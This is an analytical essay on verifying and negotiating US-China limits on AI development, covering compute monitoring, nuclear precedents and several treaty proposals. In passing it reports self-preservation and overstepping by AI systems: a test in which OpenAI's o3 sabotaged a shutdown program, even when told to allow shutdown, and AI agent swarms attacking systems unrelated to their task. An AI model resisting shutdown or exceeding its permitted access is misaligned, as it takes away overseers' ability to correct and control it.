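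Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, trace the difficulty to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes much else. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates this with Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles and biotechnology. Missiles in silos are easy to recognize from orbit, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to any weapon. The superpowers had similar trouble when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it.

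A large AI data center is almost as easy to spot as a missile base, but its purpose is as hard to determine as that of a fermenter, which can make vaccines or biological weapons. The same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies. Daley notes that a foreign monitor could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organizes its research.

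### From a limit to a building

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip of the Nvidia H100 class can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip achieves 40% of that rate, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

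That many chips are hard to overlook because they use so much power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the run would need about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes use.

But better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, but the table is based on the assumption that the amount of computing needed halves every year.

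| Years after signing | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW |

After two years, a developer could stay within the limit and still build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. The governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to look for a site with 8,000 chips instead of 32,000. Faster chips would shrink the site further.

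Inspectors could also miss a short training run. If they visited a site once a year on a random day, they would have only a 25% chance of arriving during a 90-day run. Daley argues that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives no warning at all. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a cheater has more time before its rival responds, so an agreement on training would need nearly continuous monitoring.

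### What inspectors could use

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm that a country's declared work is what the country says it is, and that no large group of chips is doing undeclared work. The paper describes six layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence by itself.

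The table combines their assessments with Scher and Thiergart's and with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware.

| Method | What it can show | Does it exist today? | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | No central registry exists | Under a year |
| Data-center inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are there and stay there | Yes, as a method | Little, once governments grant access |
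| Monitoring built into chips | Where a chip is and what it computes | Only in part | 18 months to four years, then about four more to spread |
| Devices attached to the network | What data chips exchange | Not in a form rivals could trust | Up to two years for one version, then perhaps a year to install |
| Power sensors and repeat calculations | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Power meters do, but not the full system | Years of research |
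| Outside surveillance | Where large data centers are | Yes | None |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Yes, in other fields | Little |

### Counting chips

Under a chip registry, each owner would report its chips and their locations, and update the entry whenever it sold or moved one. Inspectors could then visit a data center with a list of serial numbers and ask to see a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, even in a data center with 100,000 chips.

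New chips are the easier part to check. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data center where it will run. But they would also have to enter the factories that supply Huawei, and Beijing has strong reason to keep those secret while the United States is using export controls to try to hold them back.

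Chips already in use are much harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, another 1.1 million are in China, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for. A million H100-class chips could carry out about 30 runs like the one in the example at once. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for six such runs today and 25 after two years.

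A registry therefore has to be almost complete before it can rule out a secret run. But it is useful long before then, because it gives inspectors a list of sites to visit and makes large unexplained purchases easier to spot. Its benefits also grow over time, since chips wear out and their replacements would come from monitored factories.

### Watching the chips work

An inspector who finds every chip in its place still doesn't know what the chips are doing. The crudest solution is to switch them off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever inspectors could not be confident that chips were being used within the rules. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown with existing technology, because an idle data center draws little power and produces little heat. But companies would lose the use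 of very expensive equipment, so most research on verification looks for ways to let permitted work continue.

One idea is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model. A model that answers questions mostly sends out text, which is very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment, but not the company's code.

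That approach depends on training still needing fast connections. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. Frontier models are far larger, but a limit on connections could become less effective while a treaty is in force.

Inspectors could also check a company's account of its work by repeating part of it. The company would save snapshots of a model's weights during training and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result. They would do this in a separate data center that both governments trusted, so that neither side could steal the model. Power meters at the company's site would help them estimate the total computing done there, and the declared work would have to account for nearly all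 of it.

The amount of unexplained work that monitoring can tolerate depends on the limit. A data center with 100,000 chips has nine million chip-days in a 90-day period, and the run in the example takes 2.9 million. If the company can account for 90% of its chips' time, the remaining 900,000 chip-days are too few for a forbidden run. After two years of the assumed progress, though, the same run would take only 720,000, so the unexplained time would be enough. Monitoring that was good enough when the governments signed could become inadequate without anyone tampering with it. Unexplained time at several sites could also add up to enough for a forbidden run.

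Software can also guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which such a program identified AI training with 95% accuracy. The operators in that test were not trying to fool the program, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems.

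### Putting the inspector inside the chip

The chips themselves would provide the most precise monitoring. A chip could count its own operations, keep a protected record of the programs it ran, or prove roughly where it was. To check a chip's location, a server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

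Some of the necessary hardware is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations and a protected area that can confirm which software is running. But Nvidia designed these features for debugging and for customers who rent computers from strangers, not to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Ansari also notes that the protected area did not yet work across several chips at once, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

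The slow spread of new chips is a serious problem. If development takes 18 months to four years and the new chips take another four years to become common, the system will be ready in about five and a half to eight years. At the assumed rate of software progress, the run in the example would by then need only about 125 to 700 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that this kind of monitoring does not weaken as runs get smaller, because each chip carries its own monitor. That is true of chips with monitors, but older chips without them would become more dangerous over the same period.

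Rivals would also have to trust the manufacturer. China would be unlikely to rely on an American company to build monitors into Chinese data centers, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei. Attached devices may be easier to accept because they can work with existing chips, and engineers from both countries could design and inspect them together. Scher and Thiergart favor putting the chip and a separate security processor in a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They think one version could be ready for testing in less than two years.

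### Looking for what a country has not declared

Each side could use satellites to look for the other's data centers without its permission. A data center with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searches satellite images for such signs. The software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

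In the example, the forbidden run starts at 32 megawatts, well above the 10-megawatt line, and falls to 8 megawatts after two years. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt line rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined country might still hide 10,000 chips or more. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification do.

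This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, but the two methods work best together. If a registry has accounted for most chips, analysts know roughly how large a hidden site could be and can concentrate on places big enough to hold it.

Satellites may miss a secret training run, but the engineers, electricians, managers and suppliers it needs may notice it. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as ready to use but consider their effect uncertain, because it depends so much on how many people know and how loyal they are. Interviews have the same weakness, though an inspector who questions several employees separately may notice that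 their stories don't match.

These methods would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. American AI researchers publicly resign and criticize their employers, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state secret to foreign inspectors would risk prison. An agreement could promise to protect whistleblowers in both countries, but Washington would have little reason to believe Beijing would honor that promise. Espionage would remain the alternative, but it can be slow. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only when a scientist defected.

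Several imperfect methods used together can be much more likely to catch a violation than one alone. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will catch it. But a government that decides to cheat will prepare for all three, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The best combinations therefore use very different kinds of evidence, such as factory records, power readings and testimony.

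### Is it harder than inspecting nuclear sites?

Mauricio Baker, who also led the study of the six layers, thinks governments have handled problems this difficult before. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker considers the main objections a government might raise to AI inspections and, for each, looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar objection.

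Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so there is a precedent for disclosing the locations of data centers, though governments might still refuse. They might also object to the expense, but Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. Another obstacle is that AI inspections have no precedent, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers let inspectors examine their intermediate-range missiles before they opened up their long-range forces.

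Baker also found that the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations. This is encouraging, but only a few states ever tried to cheat under the strongest systems, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

Baker says AI inspection would be about as hard as nuclear inspection, but only if substantial preparation came first. Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Three years later, Ansari still lists on-chip meters among the methods with no working prototype, and neither the United States nor China inspects the other's data centers.

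Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable target. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb. If that amount had halved every year, inspectors would soon have had to look for grams. Baker's comparison is persuasive for training runs that fill a large building, but becomes less persuasive as they need less space.

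### The case against

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could learn what they need to know by counting chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with one under the INF Treaty. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Researchers can examine an AI model's internal workings, but no comparable measurement would convince experts on both sides that the model is harmless.

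An agreement could instead require each developer to test its models before release. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested. Scher and Thiergart think secure chips could eventually make this possible, but they warn that the science of testing is at an early stage. A government could therefore prove that its model had passed a test without proving that the model was safe.

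Software progress and the capabilities that developers add to a model after training both weaken any limit based on training. Daley therefore proposes a more modest agreement in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no cap on the runs. Each would get some warning of what its rival was building. A government that expected to win the race outright would still refuse, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

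Daley also fears that better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI can piece together secrets from data that look harmless, so a series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Once a government realizes this, it allows less access. Its rival then has more doubts and demands more access, which makes the first government more suspicious.

Opponents at home can exploit the same doubts, as critics of a test ban did with Albert Latter's theory of muffled explosions. Critics of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless. Engineers can't say how much risk is acceptable, just as seismologists couldn't say whether three inspections a year were enough or seven were needed.

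Daley suggests that scientists from both countries test possible methods together before their governments commit to positions, measuring what each method detects and what sensitive information it exposes. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Some cooperation on AI has started. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of how the two countries might verify AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can work together. The study does not commit either government, but it shows that experts on both sides are willing to discuss inspections.

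### Which rules could they check?

With access to each other's sites, the United States and China could already check how many chips a declared data center holds and whether those chips are switched off. Even without access, each could see the other building very large data centers. A complete halt at known sites would be easier to verify than a milder rule that let the chips run within limits. But neither government wants a halt, so it is among the rules they are least likely to accept.

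A cap on the size of training runs might become checkable in about three years if engineers started now on devices that attach to existing chips. Rules requiring safety tests might become checkable on a similar schedule, although inspectors could confirm only that a company had run the tests. In both cases, the two sides would first have to find most of the world's advanced chips. They would also have to keep lowering the cap as software improved. If software improved as fast as in the example, the cap might work for only a few years before the forbidden runs became too small to find, though that could still be worthwhile if safety researchers used the time well.

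A ban on letting AI improve itself without human control would be harder to check. If the work used thousands of chips, future monitoring might reveal which programs they had run, but it could not show whether the people in charge understood the results or simply approved them.

No known method can verify limits on small models, which may need only a few chips, or on research into better algorithms, which can begin with a few people and an idea. Rules about how armed forces use AI are mostly unverifiable too. Baker and colleagues note that a narrow military system often needs little computing power, so it would fall below the scale their methods cover. A drone that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. The understanding Bessent described, that humans would remain involved in major military decisions,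 therefore depends on each government's word. If one side broke it, the other might find out only after an attack, if at all.

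## What AI agreements have been proposed, and would both sides gain by signing?

Even if inspectors could check a limit perfectly, both governments would have to prefer signing it to racing. Proposals for managing the rivalry range from a treaty banning large training runs to a standing threat of sabotage with no treaty. Five questions help compare them: what they limit, whom they bind, what happens after a breach, what each side gets, and how they end. The hardest question to settle is what each side gets, because the United States is ahead and wants to stay there.

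### A leader's deal and a follower's deal

A limit on AI can preserve the American lead, lengthen it or wipe it out, depending on the limit's terms. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lead equals about eight points. If both countries stop, China stays eight points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both go half as fast, the gap is still eight points, but China needs 14 months to cover it. If both accept a ceiling that American models have already reached, China catches up.

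Washington would prefer one of the first two designs and Beijing the third. Anthropic wants American policymakers to "lock in" the US lead, while Chinese commentators already see calls for a slowdown as containment. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recalls a conversation in Beijing about how the superpowers built nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. "That did not end well for the ..." the columnist's counterpart replied. This is only one remark, but it shows how a precedent that encourages Americans can worry the country that is behind.

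Shared danger could make a deal attractive to both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leadership in AI is worth 100 points, and that in a race the United States has a 70% chance of winning them all and China 30%. The race may also end in a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs each country another 100 points. An agreement removes that risk and divides the 100 points.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | What the US expects from racing | What China expects from racing | American shares that both prefer to racing |
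|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | None |
| 1% | 68.3 | 28.7 | 68.3 to 71.3 |
| 10% | 53 | 17 | 53 to 83 |
| 20% | 36 | 4 | 36 to 96 |

Each percentage point of risk adds three points to the range of deals both governments would accept. They don't need to agree about the risk, but the more frightened one will accept a smaller share, so each has a reason to hide its fear.

Even if the division is fair, China has to believe that it will keep its share. At a 10% risk, a deal that gives China 40 points is much better for it than racing. But the United States, with better models and more chips, might later break out of the deal. If a breakout would leave China with nothing, China should sign only if it puts the chance of one below 57.5%. At a 1% risk, the United States would offer at most 31.7 points, and China should refuse if it puts the chance of a breakout above about 9%.

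James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a fight and still fail to reach one, because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. The United States has a similar worry about a common ceiling, since it would be more dangerous if China broke the limit after catching up.

### A ban on large training runs

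*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would let China catch up, but only to a low limit on training compute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²³ that further train existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models much smaller than today's best. Companies could keep selling the models they already had.

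The treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100-class chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than seven months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which inspectors would police by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. This restriction may be the hardest to accept, because it would stop scientists from pursuing ideas as well as companies from building things.

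The United States and China would run the system through a two-member council in which each has a veto. Other countries could join later. A technical body could change the limits in an emergency, but the changes would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the NPT.

The draft treats any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. Members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and if necessary disrupt the project, even in a country that had never joined.

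Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty gives up the American lead. China would gain an equal vote and an end to a race that it is losing, but would have to open its data centers and chip factories and abandon its hope of overtaking the United States. Both countries would lose the benefits of better general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. That is a good bargain if the chance of human extinction is around 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts believe, but a poor one for a government that thinks the danger is tiny. They accept that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

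### Amodei's pacing plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps to slow AI progress without stopping it. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible."

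His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation and added some promises by Anthropic. The table separates what the company has committed to from what depends on others.

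| Measure | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Under way |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build better ones | Anthropic | Promised as an experiment |
| Delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining | Anthropic | Announced |
| The same kind of wait for all frontier developers, at first 60 to 90 days | Congress | Proposed |
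| Government power to block dangerous releases and internal training | Congress | Proposed |
| A slowdown shared with China | Both governments | A goal without terms |

Anthropic can drop its own promises at any time, although its evaluators might make that embarrassing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

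Critics who want a much longer slowdown think these delays would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These figures are uncertain medians from that one model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving toward a cliff in fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He calculates that if there were six more generations of models, the waits would total 84 days.

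Whether the plan needs China's cooperation depends on how much time safety research needs. In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the American lead. If the United States delayed by a year and China kept up its pace without copying, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that America has time for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls. The plan could therefore gain the year or two by holding China back or by making a deal with it, but holding China back makes a deal harder to reach.

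Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, longer than any plausible lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. A pause is a credible signal because a country bent on dominance wouldn't give its rival time to catch up. It is also risky, since a three-month pause would use up almost half of a seven-month lead.

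### Giving up pressure in return for pacing

Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to permanent second place, so Washington should use the threat of "throttling" China to get a slowdown that binds both countries. The obvious things to restrict are advanced chips and the machines that make them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had already argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for the United States.

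In the earlier bargaining example, such a threat shifts the range of acceptable deals in America's favor without widening it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and throttling cuts China's chance of winning from 30% to 10%. China then expects −1 point from racing instead of 17, and the United States expects 71 instead of 53. China would accept a worse deal, but America would insist on a better one, so the range is still 30 points wide.

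The threat of restrictions could still persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, if China believed that the US would impose them if it refused to sign and lift them if it agreed. American policy gives it reason to doubt both. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US technology controls as stuck between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, criticizes the Trump administration for being willing to relax chip restrictions to suit business interests. If Washington relaxes the restrictions for commercial reasons, it can't also offer to relax them in exchange for a slowdown. But many supporters of chip controls want to keep them whatever China does, so Beijing can't be sure that signing would end them.

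China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A trade fight could make both countries poorer and more hostile to each other before they discussed AI.

### Waiting for danger signs

A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post proposed that the American and Chinese presidents sign a treaty restricting AI development only when models came close to threatening the whole world. A network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would use their control of computing power to make developers cooperate. The same terms would apply to both countries, instead of one-sided American export controls.

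Countries would give up little when they signed this treaty, and people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive could all support it. A government that thinks the danger is decades away would expect to give up nothing for decades. Equal rules on chips would also give China something it wants.

The two sides would struggle to agree that the danger had arrived. By then, one country would probably be ahead and hoping to win, and its experts would be under pressure to call the model safe. The other side's experts would have an incentive to call it dangerous, and safety tests are still too crude to settle such a dispute. The treaty would work better if governments agreed in advance on specific triggers, such as a model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, and if the limits then applied automatically unless both sides voted to lift them. But models broke into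 real companies' systems in 2026, so some people would say that the trigger had already been reached, and signing would then mean accepting the limits immediately.

### Chips for members only

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law, proposed "Chips for Peace," a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep outsiders from undercutting them, mainly by controlling the supply of AI chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

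The club could start without China. Smaller countries would gain access to AI that they can't build, and the United States would keep its lead and gain allies in enforcing its controls. But China would gain only if it could join on terms it accepted, and until then the club would resemble today's export controls with more countries enforcing them.

Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A club could reduce that risk by offering access to models over the internet instead of shipping chips, because it could cut off that access, but this would leave members more dependent on the United States.

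### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A government might begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. To make deterrence more stable, the paper suggests that states build data centers far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

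This kind of deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, and it gives the weaker country some protection against being permanently overtaken. It also applies to a state that has broken a treaty. But according to the South China Morning Post article, it would be a "profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate into a shooting war.

Deterrence by sabotage is more useful as the enforcement behind an agreement than as a substitute for one, partly because of the risk of false alarms. Suppose each government has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed. Over ten years, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 64%. Nobody knows the real figure, but secrecy raises it and inspections would lower it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also lets members disrupt a forbidden project, but it would first give both sides a written limit,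 inspectors and a way to settle disputes.

The table compares the six proposals. Several of them are only outlines, so some entries are inferences from their general approach.

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | After a breach | What each side gets | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Training and research | Eventually every country | Sanctions, then disruption | Both get less danger, China gets equal status, the US gives up its lead | When both agree that AI is safe enough |
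| Amodei's plan | Speed of progress | Anthropic now, others only by law or treaty | Legal penalties, but none for voluntary promises | The US keeps its lead and its chip controls, China gets a slightly slower rival | No date |
| Throttling for pacing | Speed of progress | Both countries | The restrictions return | China gets relief from restrictions, the US gets a slower rival | Open |
| Conditional treaty | Unsafe models, once danger signs appear | Both countries, then others | Loss of computing power | Both stay free until then, China gets equal chip rules | Open |
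| Chips for Peace | Members' frontier AI and outsiders' chips | Members | Loss of chips | Members share the benefits, China gains little unless it joins | Open |
| Threat of sabotage | Attempts to gain dominance | Nobody by consent | Sabotage | Neither faces a dominant rival | When the threat stops being credible |

### How would an agreement end?

Few proposals include much detail on how the agreement would end, but a government may refuse to join if it doesn't know how it could leave. Finke compared the exit terms of earlier treaties and designed exit terms for a cap on training compute.

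| Agreement | Length | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months |
| Finke's AI agreement | Five years, plus two | Four months |

Under Finke's terms, the parties would set up an organization to work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If they could not agree on its conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

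The four-month notice period is based on how fast companies can build data centers. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so if members gave notice when construction began, they would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short. Only about 28% of 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of that length or less.

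The figure applies better to an outsider than to a rival inside the agreement, which already has data centers. A member could prepare its data and software in secret, give notice, and start a large run on the day its obligations ended. The other side could do the same only if it had also prepared. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips intact makes breakout quick. Destroying the chips and the factories might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end many harmless uses of AI.

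A fixed end date is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is safe. If developers expect no renewal, they will spend the last months preparing to race, much as players in a repeated game stop cooperating when they know which round is the last. Conditions based on safety research would be more accurate but harder to judge. Finke also considers lifting the limits after a period without AI accidents, but a country that wanted to keep them could stage an accident.

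Whether limits continue or lapse by default matters as much as the date. In Scher and colleagues' council, both countries must agree to any change, so either could keep the limits in place forever. In Finke's version, limits lapse unless the parties renew them. Scher and colleagues' rule better protects against lifting the limits out of impatience, while Finke's gives the country that is behind more confidence that it won't be stuck there.

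### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an AI treaty and break it. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. Because China is behind, it would gain from any limit that slowed the United States. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

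They also consider inspection almost impossible, because the same model can draft a contract or a phishing email without any change an inspector could see. Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and to go as fast as possible. They cite estimates that Western control of these supplies will lose half its strength in five to ten years. They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the inspection argument and these estimates.

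The two legal systems do differ, and Washington would be foolish to rely on China's word. But a government that can order its companies to cheat can also order them to comply. Its choice depends on what it gains by cheating and how likely it is to be caught. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale over biological weapons, which nobody could check, and mostly kept to the limits on missiles that satellites could count. That record supports refusing an agreement that lacks inspections, but it doesn't support refusing every agreement.

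Denying China chips also requires much of the knowledge that Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors can't get. They want controls on cloud computing and on chips already sold, and they describe how smugglers and cloud customers get around today's rules. A government has to be able to find chips to keep them from a rival, so a chip registry would help with both export controls and inspections.

Denial would not protect Americans from their own AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in seven. If such behavior becomes dangerous in stronger models, developing AI as fast as possible brings that danger sooner, whatever China does.

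### Would the companies gain most?

Some critics suspect that AI companies want rules to protect their market. A large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up, and a limit on progress could freeze the ranking of companies as well as countries. Lotz notes that Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

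The details of his plan only partly fit that suspicion. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, neither of which helps Anthropic much. But the plan would let Anthropic keep selling its models, and its strictest limits on China would weaken foreign competitors. Legislators can reduce the conflict of interest by writing the rules themselves and applying them only to the few frontier companies.

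Governments may have to write the rules anyway, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A pact to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than making a deal with each other. China's government could give its companies a similar order, so antitrust law is more of an obstacle to private promises than to a treaty.

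### Which deals could both sides want?

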